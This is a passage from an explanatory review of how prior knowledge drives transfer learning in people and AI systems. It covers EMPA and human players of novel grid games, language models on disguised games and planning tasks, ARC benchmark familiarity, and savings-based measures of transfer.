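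To find out which assumptions could produce such learning, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues wrote a program that starts with them (*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, 2021). The program, EMPA (Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent), receives a list of the objects on the screen and their positions, so it doesn't have to learn to see. It also starts with part of the Video Game Description Language, a notation for simple games. A description in this language specifies the kinds of object in a game, including whether they move by themselves and whether they chase or avoid others. It also specifies what happens when two kinds touch, such as one pushing, destroying or picking up the other, and the conditions for winning and losing. For EMPA, these conditions are always that no objects of some kind are left.

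With ten kinds of object, there are more than $3.6 \times 10^{37}$ possible games. EMPA uses the Bayesian method described earlier to update their probabilities, with its own actions and the states of the screen as evidence. It starts by giving every description the same probability, so its assumptions about the rules of games come from what the language can express. In that language, objects of one kind all behave alike, and the same contact has the same effect every time. EMPA can therefore discard every description in which red blocks are harmless after one fatal collision with a red block.

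EMPA explores by planning to bring together kinds of objects that it hasn't yet observed in contact. To win, it simulates possible futures under the most probable description of the game and gives extra credit to those that reach subgoals or get closer to them.

Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games, with 20 people per game. Every object was a block of plain colour, and the colours differed from player to player, so nobody could recognise a key or a monster. They discarded the results of anyone who had played a game before. They measured learning efficiency as

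$$\kappa = \frac{c}{L} \times \frac{c}{n},$$

where $c$ is the number of levels a player finishes, $L$ the number the game has and $n$ the number of steps the player takes.

In *Bait*, for instance, the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key. The typical person and EMPA both finish all five levels within about 1,000 steps, for an efficiency of $1 \times 5/1000 = 0.005$. Double DQN won two levels in 250,000 steps and no more within a million. Even if we count only the first 250,000 steps, its efficiency is $0.4 \times 2/250{,}000$, about 1,600 times lower.

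EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's in 79 of the 90 games. Double DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient in 22. That gap partly reflects the network's design, because people usually finish these games within 1,000 actions, while the network is still pressing keys at random. Tsividis and colleagues say they don't regard Double DQN as a serious model of human learning.

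When Tsividis and colleagues replaced EMPA's planned exploration with random exploration, it failed in many games, even though it kept the same assumptions about objects and rules. Weakening its planning also caused failures. These failures are a further problem for the claim that nine tenths of human performance is transfer. Prior knowledge and the ability to reason with it depend on each other, so it may be impossible to assign a fixed share of the result to either.

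EMPA shows that assumptions of this kind are enough for learning at about human speed, but it can't show that people make the same ones, and in some respects they don't. After finding one way to win, EMPA may keep looking for others, while people seem to assume that a game has only one. Pouncy and Gershman (2022), in *Inductive biases in theory-based reinforcement learning*, found that people have expectations about the content of the rules as well as the form rules can take. A program with these expectations learned more like people do.

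A commenter on the AI Alignment Forum post *Building AIs that learn and think like people* objects that much of EMPA is hard-coded and that its designers tuned it to their own set of games. The objection is partly fair. Of the 27 basic games, 17 came from an existing competition, but Tsividis and colleagues wrote the other ten and all the variants. More importantly, every game uses the notation in which EMPA forms its hypotheses. The games are new to EMPA, but its developers knew this type of game thoroughly.

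In the grid game described at the beginning, pushing a grey block lowers a barrier some distance away. EMPA's hypotheses cover only the effects objects have on each other when they touch, so none of them fits the barrier. A person who has used a light switch could guess the rule, because they have seen that pressing one object can change another across the room.

In later tests, EMPA did less well against people. In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used twelve games of the same type and had 32 adults play six each. People solved 75% of levels, EMPA 64%, Double DQN 28%, and the best of eight language models that reason at length before acting 65%. These percentages are only roughly comparable, because people had a minute per level and the programs had a limited number of steps. To win a level again after winning it once, people needed a median of 32 steps, EMPA 34 and Double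 DQN 189.

### People in new games and new board games

Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025) used the same type of game in *Language and Experience* to study how much people learn from advice as well as from playing. They recruited 122 people online and excluded two who couldn't finish even one level in three or more games. After a short tutorial game, each of the remaining 120 played five of ten games, again with coloured squares for objects, and had 15 lives to get through four levels. One group learned only by playing, and two other groups also received written advice from an earlier player, either a person or the researchers' own program.

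Without advice, the median participant solved nine of the ten games within ten lives. Nobody played all ten, so this presumably means that the typical player finished in nine of the games. Double DQN solved no levels in ten lives. The human result is impressive because the squares gave no clue to their meaning, although the tutorial had taught everyone how such games work.

The exceptions show the limits of people's prior knowledge. In *avoidGeorge*, which requires fast planning to protect allies, the median person completed none of the four levels. In *relational*, players have to discover that combining objects creates new ones. A quarter of them tested combinations systematically and did about as well as the program, but 40% solved fewer than two levels. Adults who all count as having "human prior knowledge" can evidently differ greatly in how well they explore.

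Advice from another person reduced the median number of attempts from 4 to 2.25. It helped most when the rules were obscure and least when success depended on dexterity. It could also mislead. One player read that the harmless green blocks in *avoidGeorge* were dangerous and avoided them for three whole rounds. People also bring the ability to use a stranger's description of a game, which studies in which everyone plays alone don't measure.

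In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how people think about a game when they know the rules but have not yet played. They wrote 121 board games related to noughts and crosses, varying the size of the board, how many pieces make a row, who may move twice, and whether completing a row wins or loses. More than 1,000 people took part. One group of 238 judged how likely each game was to end in a draw or a win for the first player. They had at least a minute to think and an empty board on which to try out moves.

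A simple model called the Intuitive Gamer explained 81% of the variation in people's average judgements. Using one half of the participants' answers to predict the other half's explained about as much (82%). The model simulates a game about six times to estimate who tends to win, looking one move ahead and favouring moves that extend the player's own row, block the opponent's or lie near the centre. A model that searches about five moves ahead explained 65%, and one that moves at random explained 47%. So people do some reasoning about a game before they first play it, but they don't calculate deeply.

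Another 302 people then played 40 of the games, plus noughts and crosses, against each other. The Intuitive Gamer explained their moves better than the other two models in 37 of the 41 games. It did worse in noughts and crosses, where people weren't beginners, and in some games where completing a row loses, which makes the habit of building rows a mistake.

The games' familiarity also partly explains how quickly people think about them. In all of them, players place pieces in empty cells, and Collins and colleagues describe the games as novel within a genre that many people know. The model's preferences for extending and blocking rows suit that genre but would help little in a game about capturing territory. The experiments don't test wholly unfamiliar games, though people may well think just as quickly about those.

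### Innate, universal and learned knowledge

The knowledge people bring to a new game comes from different sources. Some of it may be *innate*, present without any learning. Some is *universal*, acquired by everyone because we all live among solid objects that fall when dropped. The rest is *cultural*, like the knowledge that keys open doors, that princesses need rescuing and that the left arrow key moves things left. Cultural knowledge is especially important when comparing people with machines because it varies from person to person.

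The theory of *core knowledge*, which the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke did most to develop, concerns the earliest knowledge people bring to a game. It holds that infants already have separate systems for objects, agents, number and space. The evidence comes largely from what infants seem to expect. Dubey and colleagues cite studies in which babies of two months treat objects as connected, bounded wholes. Babies begin to group things by similarity at three to five months, and recognise individual objects quickly and accurately only at 18 to 24 months. But early knowledge isn't necessarily innate, since even a baby of two months may have learned it by looking at things.

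Dubey and colleagues suggest that the earlier children acquire a kind of knowledge, the more it matters in games, with objects first, then similarity, then meaning and affordances. This rests on a ranking of only four items, and the order changes depending on how one measures the effect of each mask. Their other results show that how much players slow down without some knowledge doesn't reveal where that knowledge came from. Turning gravity sideways and reversing the arrow keys each raised the time to about three minutes, with no significant difference between them. Yet everyone has lifelong experience of gravity, while arrow keys are a recent convention that only computer users know.

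Comparing children with adults should help separate core knowledge from cultural knowledge, since children have core knowledge but fewer years of culture. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared the two groups in Crafter, a simplified relative of the building game Minecraft. Players had up to 20 minutes to explore and no stated goal. Adults did better than children on four of five measures of exploration, such as how many achievements they unlocked and how much of the map they saw.

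The children also brought cultural knowledge to the game, though. Of the 26 whose results Lidayan and colleagues analysed, 92% had played video games and 77% had played Minecraft, compared with 79% and 54% of the 24 adults. The children did worse despite having more relevant experience, which suggests that age brings other advantages, perhaps in planning or persistence. Children under eight would have been more informative, but the game proved too hard for them.

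Knowing less may be an advantage in some tasks. In *Exploring Exploration*, Kosoy, Collins and colleagues (2020) argue that children may be more open than adults to new kinds of learning simply because they know less, and cite evidence that children explore more. But they note that experiments with children had not used the kinds of environment in which AI researchers train their programs, so it is unclear how far the findings apply to games.

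There is even less evidence about adults who don't play games. The experiments with platform games, coloured blocks and board games recruited online workers, and none specifically sought people without gaming experience. Among adults in general, past gaming seems to help mainly with new games of a similar genre. That would fit the doubts about *far transfer*, but the evidence is only correlational.

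The most relevant work on culture dates from 1994. *Cognitive Socialization by Computer Games in Two Cultures* (Greenfield, Camaioni and colleagues, 1994) studied how people master computer games in the United States and Italy, which then differed in their exposure to computers. *Video games as cultural artifacts* (1994) summarises the finding that computer games both use and develop skill in the "iconic code" of computer graphics, the conventions by which images on a screen stand for things. If so, experienced players seem to learn quickly partly because they can already read a screen, a skill other people have to acquire first.

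Two wealthy Western countries in the early 1990s are a narrow sample of human cultures, and people's experience with screens has changed greatly since then. These studies don't show whether an adult who grew up without screens would finish the original platform game in two minutes or ten.

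## What language models bring to a task they have never seen

Unlike people, language models don't grow up among solid objects, but their training text describes more games than anyone could play in a lifetime. Their prior knowledge comes from roughly three layers of training, and they are also given information when they play. Each of these sources could help with the grid game in a different way.

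### Layers of experience

Pretraining text is by far the largest layer, and it includes web pages, books and computer code. A model that has read code in which a switch opens a door could get the idea that a block might work a switch. But reading about a game doesn't guarantee skill at it. Connect Four is a simple game that people have written a great deal about. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (Rada and Lisý, 2026), three leading models each played ten games of it against a search program that sometimes makes mistakes, and they lost all 30. They made only about ten moves per game on average, half as many as a player makes in a perfectly played game.

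Developers next train the model on worked solutions, in which a person or another model writes out the steps to an answer. These can teach methods, such as noting what changed after each key press or testing one guess at a time. *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games* (2026) uses such material, transcripts of models playing 17 conversational games, to study transfer between games. In one game, two players question each other to find out whether they are looking at the same grid. A model that learned from these transcripts to ask informative questions might also choose informative key presses.

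Developers then train the model with reinforcement learning on many generated tasks whose answers a program can check. If these tasks include grid worlds with switches, the first level of the grid game involves *near transfer*. If they are all mathematics and programming, the model may bring only general habits to the game, such as checking its work.

Practice at reaching set goals may also leave a model poor at choosing its own. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) compared five models with 175 people in a game about brewing potions. Players chose which potion to attempt and had to discover its recipe by trial and error. People gradually explored and learned to make various potions, while most models either kept making one they had already worked out or did surprisingly badly. The conclusions held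 when nonsense words replaced the potions and ingredients, so the potion story didn't cause the difference, but the experiment can't show whether training did. It is still relevant to the grid game, where nobody tells the player the goal.

Finally, a model can use what it receives at test time, including instructions, examples and the notes that its *harness* keeps. *TextAtari* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) turned 23 Atari games into text and varied only this information. In one condition the model gets just the usual descriptions of the screen. Others add a summary of the manual or an excerpt of expert play, and another replaces nouns such as "ghost" and "ball" with "item". But even with the nouns hidden, the model first receives a synopsis of the game and its goals, so it can still identify the game.

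Some systems also train the model further on a new puzzle's examples before answering, a method called test-time training. Chollet and colleagues credit it with the top scores in the 2024 and 2025 ARC competitions. In the grid game, a system could train on its moves from the first level before playing the second.

### Changing the names and keeping the rules

Nobody can list everything in a model's training data, so researchers often change the surface of a task and check whether the model can still do it. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues altered familiar tasks, for example by asking for sums in base nine instead of base ten, and the models of the time did much worse. Base nine changes the rules slightly as well as the appearance. A *disguised task* in the strict sense keeps every rule, so it is just as hard as the original for a program that only manipulates symbols.

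Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, disguised 35 games whose rules are written as logical statements in a formal language. One rule, for instance, is that a cell becomes empty when a piece leaves it. The disguised versions use random strings, placeholders such as "term1", or unrelated dictionary words such as "chair" in place of the meaningful names. The models read the rules and five rounds of moves, then had to write out the resulting position. The table gives the share of positions that each model got exactly right.

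| Model | Original names | Random strings | Placeholders | Dictionary words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 64% | 58% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% | 41% | 43% | 31% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 39% | 8% | 8% | 1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13% | 6% | 1% | 0.1% |

Świechowski and colleagues call the overall drop mild, which is fair for Gemini 2.5 Pro but not for GPT-OSS. With random strings, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about an eighth of its score, while GPT-OSS lost about four fifths. The disguise also lowered scores more over longer sequences. With placeholders, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 9 percentage points after one move and 18 after ten.

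All four models did worst with dictionary words, probably because they carried over the words' usual meanings. This is *negative transfer*, and it also happened with the original names. In one game, *farmers*, a player would expect that buying or growing one kind of goods means losing any other kind, but the rules leave this out. The Gemini models simulated the game as if that rule were there. Yet when Świechowski and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether the description contained mistakes, it pointed out the omission. It could evidently read the rules correctly, but it simulated the game the way such games normally work.

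More recent models tend to lose less performance when familiar names are removed from a task. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested models on 360 newly generated planning tasks, such as restacking blocks or delivering packages, and then replaced every name with a random string. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks with the original names and 231 with the random ones, a loss of 6%. GPT-5 lost 26% (205 to 152) and DeepSeek-R1 lost 41% (157 to 93), while the older GPT-4.1 went from 20 to none. Even with random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved almost as many tasks as Scorpion Maidu (234), a specialised planning program that won part of a 2023 competition and is unaffected by the names.

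A recent study still found a large drop, however. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, renamed the terms of a block-stacking task step by step. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with all the original names to 40% with none of them. The model never refused to try, but it wrote malformed actions, or actions that were impossible in the current position, more and more often.

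### Tic-tac-toe as a number game and a river crossing

Rada and Lisý disguised the familiar game of tic-tac-toe. In their first number game, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is equivalent to tic-tac-toe because the numbers fit into a three-by-three square in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. In a second version, they added 5 to every number, so the three numbers have to add up to 30. In a third, players try to cross a river 15 units wide in exactly three jumps, and each jump length from 1 to 9 is available only once.

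Nine models played 100 games of each version against a perfect opponent. The table shows the percentage of moves that were optimal, leaving out positions where every move was equally good. The last two columns show how often the name "tic-tac-toe" appeared in the model's reasoning.

| Model | Ordinary game | Sum to 15 | Sum to 30 | River | Named it: sum to 30 | Named it: river |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
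| GPT-5 nano | 88.0 | 88.8 | 78.5 | 84.4 | 42 | 48 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 70.3 | 26 | 19 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.1 | 90.1 | 77.9 | 83.5 | 54 | 74 |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.2 | 96.7 | 97.1 | 95.3 | 58 | 86 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5 | 100 | 99.5 | 100 | 41 | 76 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9 | 100 | 98.6 | 72.1 | 63 | 44 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.1 | 100 | 99.5 | 99.1 | 44 | 71 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 83 | 98 |
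| GLM-5.2 | 95.7 | 100 | 93.7 | 95.9 | 28 | 76 |

The disguises barely lowered the scores of the three strongest models, shown in the last rows. Some smaller models did worse, but the disguise that lowered their scores differed from model to model. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite played the harder number game almost perfectly and the river crossing badly, while GPT-OSS had more trouble with the numbers.

No model played the first number game worse than ordinary tic-tac-toe, and seven played it better. People find the number game much harder than tic-tac-toe. In *Isomorphic Representations Lead to the Discovery of Different Forms* (Zhang, Johnson and Wang, 1998), 90 students played until they drew ten games in a row against a computer. One group of 30 began with a board of circles, another with the number game, and the third with a version won by the first player to collect three large circles that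 contain the same colour. The group that began with the number game needed the most games. People can see that the centre and corners of a board lie on more lines than the sides do. In the number game they have to work out that 5 belongs to four winning sums and 9 to only two, and they tended to choose large numbers.

The students then played a second version without being told that it was the same game. Playing the number game first helped them with the coloured circles, and playing with the coloured circles first slowed them down on the ordinary board. The other four orders made no significant difference, so experience with one version usually helped little with another.

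The same disguise can therefore make a task more novel for people without making it more novel for a model, so a researcher can't assume that it increases the *transfer distance* equally for both. Rada and Lisý suggest that models find the number game easy because the underlying square is a well-known puzzle that probably appears in their training text. Reading a board from lines of text may also be harder for a model than seeing one is for a person.

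### Recall or lost knowledge

A model may do worse on a disguised task because it had been recalling solutions that it can no longer find without the familiar names. Its earlier success would then be little evidence of its ability to reason. But the names may also have carried helpful knowledge, as the pictures did for Dubey and colleagues' players, who needed 1.8 minutes with them and 20 minutes without them. In that case, the model's drop would be no stronger evidence of poor reasoning than the players' slower times were.

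Several results help to separate the two explanations. The most useful concerns whether models recognise a well-known problem when its names are replaced with random ones. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning and found that it consistently identified the original problem in four of the eight planning domains, including Sokoban, a block-pushing puzzle much like the grid game. In the other four it never did. The model lost 7 of 104 tasks in the domains it recognised and 7 of 141 in the others. If recall explained its success, it should have lost far more in the domains it didn't recognise. The tasks were also new, so it could not have stored their solutions.

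Older models show a different pattern. DeepSeek-R1 lost 38 of the 50 tasks it had solved in the four well-known domains that Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised, and 26 of 107 in the other domains. GPT-5 lost 30 of 73 in the recognised domains and 23 of 132 in the others. One would expect this if the older models relied more on familiar problems, although the four recognised domains may also be harder to follow without names.

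Rada and Lisý's recognition figures are also evidence against recall. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named tic-tac-toe about equally rarely in the harder number game and the river crossing, but played one almost perfectly and the other badly. Something other than recognition must explain most of that difference. The true recognition rates could be higher, though, because a model may recognise a game without saying so. Comparing a single model's moves in the same version with and without recognition would be more informative.

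Models do worse when the names in a game are replaced with dictionary words than with random strings. Both replacements break the match with any stored description of the game, so a model that relied on recall should do about equally badly with either. The difference suggests that models use what names mean, and that a wrong meaning misleads them.

Strange names need not be a handicap in themselves. In Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *HERO'S JOURNEY*, a text game has a warrior who must work out from records of past fights which weapon defeats which guardian. In one version, the guardian's class determines the size of the weapon and its role determines the colour. A class such as "ranger" gives no hint of the right size, so a nonsense name takes away nothing useful. Nonsense names indeed made almost no difference to GPT-5.4-mini. So where a disguise does hurt, the likely reason is that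 the original names provided something the model needed. (People still did better than the models in this game, by 13% in efficient success and 30% in stating the rule, but there were only seven of them.)

Models also write more when a task is disguised, which suggests that they are working something out. GPT-5.4 wrote an average of 807 tokens (short pieces of text) per move in ordinary tic-tac-toe and 3,588 in the river crossing, and played about equally well in both. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more on the renamed planning tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, which may have caused some of its failures. A test that counts only correct answers would not show this extra writing, just as it would not show the extra steps in Luchins's water-jar problems.

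The best evidence for recall comes from small models. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two models, with three and seven billion parameters, on problems whose premises contradict familiar facts. The smaller model's accuracy fell from 64.2% to 36.0% and the larger one's from 74.8% to 41.2%. In their written reasoning, the models went back to what they had memorised instead of using the premise. Sternberg and Gastel's students also found false premises harder, but the difficulty mostly slowed them down.

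These results rule out simple recall as the main explanation for the performance of the strongest models, but not of weaker ones. The studies did not compare models with people on the same tasks. Corrêa and colleagues compared them with planning programs, and Rada and Lisý with a perfect algorithm. An adult reading a page of rules with every noun replaced by a random string would surely struggle too. Until we know how much, it is hard to say whether a loss of 6% is small by human standards.

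### The ARC colour code

Models can also show familiarity with a type of task. People see ARC puzzles as coloured grids, while models receive the same grids as digits. When the organisers tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, its reasoning included the words "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." ARC uses these colours for 3 and 6, but the organisers had not told the model the colour code or that these were ARC puzzles.

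Both Chollet and colleagues and ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) conclude that ARC data must be well represented in the model's training. This inference is reasonable because a grid of digits does not itself suggest colours. The same code uses 5 for grey, so if the harness for the grid game used that code, such a model could recognise the grey block from its digit before making a move.

The code is public, and anyone who writes a program to display the puzzles needs it. Knowing it shows familiarity with the type of puzzle but not with the answers to the secret ones. Chollet and colleagues say they can't quantify how much this familiarity affects scores or determine whether it is accidental or intentional.

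### How generated tasks make unseen ones familiar

The ARC Prize Foundation describes how a developer can make a secret test familiar to a model without seeing the test. A model writes new puzzles in the style of the public ones and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles. Boult and colleagues define novelty by the distance to the closest thing in the learner's record, so adding these puzzles to the record can make the secret puzzles less novel but never more so.

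As a rough illustration, suppose that puzzle designers draw on 50 basic changes to a grid, such as rotating a shape or filling a hole, and that each puzzle applies three different ones in order. This gives $50 \times 49 \times 48 = 117{,}600$ combinations. A model that trains on a million random puzzles will see each combination about 8.5 times on average, and the chance that it misses a particular one is about $e^{-8.5}$, or 1 in 5,000. Nearly every secret puzzle will therefore be a new example of a combination the model has trained on, but a person who has solved a hundred such puzzles will almost certainly not have seen that combination before.

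Longer combinations are harder to cover. With four changes per puzzle, there are about 5.5 million combinations, and a million random puzzles would leave 83% of them unseen. The developer can generate more puzzles, but each additional change multiplies the number needed. Real designers also invent changes that no developer has listed. Generating enough games with switches and barriers could make the first level of the grid game familiar, but still miss a later level where stepping on a blue cell swaps two objects.

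The ARC Prize Foundation believes that this kind of training, deliberate or not, has affected scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, and it advises test designers to make secret tasks differ in kind from any public examples. The mechanism is plausible, and the winners of the 2025 competition did train on synthetic puzzles. But the Foundation's evidence for the leading commercial models is the colour code, which they could have learned either by training on millions of generated puzzles or by reading a few thousand web pages about ARC.

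The Foundation also draws too sharp a contrast between models and people when it says that only models' reasoning is tied to their knowledge of a domain. Most of Gick and Holyoak's students could not solve the tumour problem until a hint led them to knowledge they already had, and people learn even simple games much more slowly when they can't recognise the objects.

### Reusing methods instead of answers

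Researchers can more directly study what a model reuses by tracing its outputs back to its training data with influence functions, which estimate how much a particular output would change if a given document had counted for slightly more in training. The documents with the greatest influence show what kind of material the model relied on.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied this method to two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using a sample of 2.5 billion tokens from their pretraining text. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and each question depended on a largely different set of documents. For simple mathematical problems, the influential documents usually contained neither the answer nor the results of the intermediate steps. Documents that influenced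 one problem tended to influence others of the same kind. Many of these documents demonstrated a method, for example with a formula or code.

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues found that larger models draw on training text related to the output in more abstract ways. But a training text's influence fell almost to zero when the order of its key phrases was reversed.

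Together the two studies are good evidence that models can carry over procedures as well as answers, but they don't establish that models can do this on tasks very different from their training data. Ruis and colleagues used simple problems, and the web has many demonstrations of how to solve them. Both studies are also about pretraining, so they can't show what models learn from millions of generated tasks.

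Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the same kind of reuse on a harder problem, the block-stacking tasks. Corrêa and colleagues found that the model often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks. This strategy is well known, and the model probably learned it from text. But the tasks were new and had as many as 477 blocks, so the model could not rely on a remembered plan and had to apply the strategy to an arrangement it had never seen. Similarly, a person might push a block onto a switch because switches open doors in other games.

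### Problems without a published answer

If a model solves a problem that no one has solved before, it can't have copied the solution from its training data, and the solution is new to the developer as well. The ARC Prize Foundation cites an example that Steve Hsu published in late 2025, in which an AI system found a new result in quantum physics. Chollet and colleagues describe the system as a loop in which one part generates ideas and another checks them.

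A model can solve an open problem by combining known techniques in a way that nobody had tried, which is a new combination in the sense used earlier. Solving an open problem therefore rules out recall of the answer but not transfer of known methods. Chollet and colleagues similarly say that such early results came in fields that a model's knowledge already covers well. To judge how far a model has gone beyond its training data, researchers would need to compare its solution with the closest earlier work and know how much the people who ran the model contributed.

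Human researchers also build on earlier methods, so this is no reason to dismiss such a result. But a model that can solve an open problem won't necessarily learn an unfamiliar game as quickly as people. Mathematics meets both of the conditions under which the ARC Prize Foundation expects models to reason well, because models can learn from a vast literature and a program can check each step of a formal proof. Its rules are also known from the start, while a player of the grid game has to discover them. And a model can abandon any number of failed attempts without making the final proof worse, but in a game scored by *action efficiency*, every wrong guess about what lowers the barrier uses up moves.

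## Measuring transfer distance through shared skills and saved practice

To find out how close two tasks are for a learner, researchers can measure how much practice on one reduces the practice needed on the other. Suppose untrained people need 40 trials to reach some standard on a task, while people who first practised a different task need 10. Transfer is then $(40-10)/40$, or 75%. Payne (1982), in *Conducting Studies of Transfer of Learning*, a US Air Force guide to testing flight simulators, gives the general formula:

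$$\text{transfer} = \frac{C - X}{C} \times 100\%,$$

where $C$ is the average number of trials, hours or errors that a control group needs to reach the criterion, and $X$ is the average for the group with earlier training. High savings mean a short *transfer distance*. Savings can also be negative. If the trained group needed 50 trials, transfer would be −25%.

The result depends heavily on the criterion. Suppose the two groups need 40 and 10 trials to reach one correct solution, and both then need 20 more to get five right in a row. Under the stricter criterion, savings fall from 75% to $(60-30)/60$, or 50%, although training still saves 30 trials. Percentages based on scores also depend on where the scale starts. In Payne's example, pilots' average grade rises from 8.75 to 10.5, which gives 20% transfer, but adding one point to every grade would reduce this to 18%.

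The choice of control group can matter even more. The adult who plays video games finished the grid game in 15 moves and the adult who doesn't took 40, so savings are 62.5% if the second adult is the control. If the control is instead a program that starts from random settings and takes 40,000 moves, savings are 99.96% for the first adult and 99.9% for the second, and the figures barely show the benefit of playing video games.

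Savings also leave out the amount of earlier training. Payne therefore describes a second measure, the transfer effectiveness ratio, which divides the number of trials saved by the number of training trials. A person who practises for 10 trials and saves 30 has a ratio of 3. A model that trains on a million generated games and also saves 30 trials has a ratio of 0.00003.

### Savings on a lever puzzle

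*Grounding Before Generalizing* (Xiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared the savings of people and four models released in late 2025. Its puzzle has seven levers and a door. On each attempt, the player operates two levers and then tries the door. The player has 30 attempts to find the three sequences that open it. In one type, a single lever unlocks three others, any of which releases the door. In the other, any of three levers unlocks the same fourth lever, which releases the door. The levers' positions and colours change from one version to the next, but the structure stays the same.

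| Player | Attempts without an earlier version | Attempts after an earlier version | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20.66 | 13.85 | 33.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 9.08 | 7.33 | 19.3% |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 15.74 | 12.92 | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.35 | 17.32 | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.77 | 17.43 | −10.5% |

Only people and Gemini showed statistically significant savings. When the criterion was finding the first solution, people went from 8.97 attempts to 4.99, a saving of 44%, and no model improved significantly. Xiang and colleagues conclude that people apply abstract knowledge of the structure immediately, while models first have to connect it to the new levers, and they call the difference qualitative.

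That conclusion is too strong, because people and models had different training. The people, tested in a 2018 experiment, had practised operating the levers in an earlier version of the task, while the models had only read that version's three solutions in their prompt. Some of what people saved on the first solution may have come from this practice rather than from knowing the structure. Comparing these people with others who had practised on levers with a different structure would separate the two effects.

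Gemini also had less room to improve. It needed fewer attempts without any help than people needed after practice, and finding three solutions takes at least three attempts. Leaving out those three attempts raises people's savings to 39% and Gemini's to 29%, which narrows the gap. Gemini's lower savings therefore don't show that the puzzle was further from its past experience. Savings measure how much a piece of training adds to what the learner already knows, and Gemini may have already known more of what could be learned from the earlier version.

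### Counting shared rules

Researchers can calculate savings only after learners have tried both tasks. Mark Singley and John Anderson wanted to predict savings in advance, so they needed a more precise unit than Thorndike and Woodworth's identical elements. They chose the condition-action rule, which pairs a situation with a response. An example is "if the goal is to delete a line and the cursor is on that line, press control-k."

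Suppose a new task requires 20 such rules, and a learner already has 15 of them from another task. If each rule takes two trials to learn, a beginner needs 40 trials and this learner needs 10, so savings are 75%, the same as the share of rules the learner already has. Singley and Anderson gave more weight to rules that are used more often. If the task uses each of the five new rules three times as often as each old one, the old rules account for only 15 of every 30 uses, and predicted savings fall to 50%.

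They tested the method in 1985 with students from a secretarial school who could type but had never used a text editor. *The Nature and Transfer of Cognitive Skills* (Taatgen, 2013) describes the experiment and reanalyses its results. For three hours a day over six days, the students used text editors to enter corrections marked on printed pages. Two of the editors, ED and EDT, show one line of text at a time and take typed commands, while the third, Emacs, shows a whole page with a cursor. One group used Emacs on all six days. The others started with ED or EDT, and some of them switched between the two after the second day. All of them used Emacs for the last two days.

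Singley and Anderson measured transfer against the progress of students who had used the new editor from the start:

$$\text{transfer} = \frac{M_{\text{learn}}(1) - M_{\text{trans}}(n)}{M_{\text{learn}}(1) - M_{\text{learn}}(n)} \times 100\%.$$

Here $M_{\text{learn}}(1)$ is a beginner's time per correction on the first day, $M_{\text{learn}}(n)$ is the time on day $n$ for someone who has used the same editor throughout, and $M_{\text{trans}}(n)$ is the time on day $n$ for someone who has just switched to it. Beginners on ED took 115 seconds per correction. On the third day, students who had spent two days on EDT took 46 seconds with ED, and those who had used ED all along took 44. Practice on EDT therefore saved 69 of the 71 seconds that practice on ED saved, so transfer was $69/71$, or 97%. Payne's formula divides the 69 seconds by the beginners' full time instead, which gives $69/115$,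 or 60%.

Most of the improvement was in the time students spent planning, so Singley and Anderson compared their predictions with transfer in planning time:

| Change of editor | Part of the work | Students | Predicted from shared rules | Taatgen's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ED to EDT | Finding the line | 87% | 68% | 81% |
| EDT to ED | Finding the line | 91% | 75% | 90% |
| ED or EDT to Emacs | Finding the line | 61% | 39% | 66% |
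| ED to EDT | Editing the line | 105% | 90% | 90% |
| EDT to ED | Editing the line | 99% | 85% | 92% |
| ED or EDT to Emacs | Editing the line | 62% | 27% | 57% |

The rule counts rank the six cases almost perfectly, but every prediction is 14 to 35 percentage points too low. Taatgen attributes this to the rules being too large as units. For example, each editor has its own keys for deleting a line, so a strict count may treat the three commands as unrelated even though only the keys differ. Taatgen splits each rule into small general steps, such as comparing or copying one piece of information, and keeps the specific keys separate. This cuts the average error from 20 points to about 6.5. However, Taatgen built the model long after the results were known, and there are only six comparisons.

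Other experiments support the general approach. In *Transfer between text editors* (1987), a model based on such rules successfully predicted training times for two screen editors that differed only in whether the verb or the noun of a command came first. *The acquisition of procedures from text* found that reused rules also predicted strong transfer between procedures for operating a simple device.

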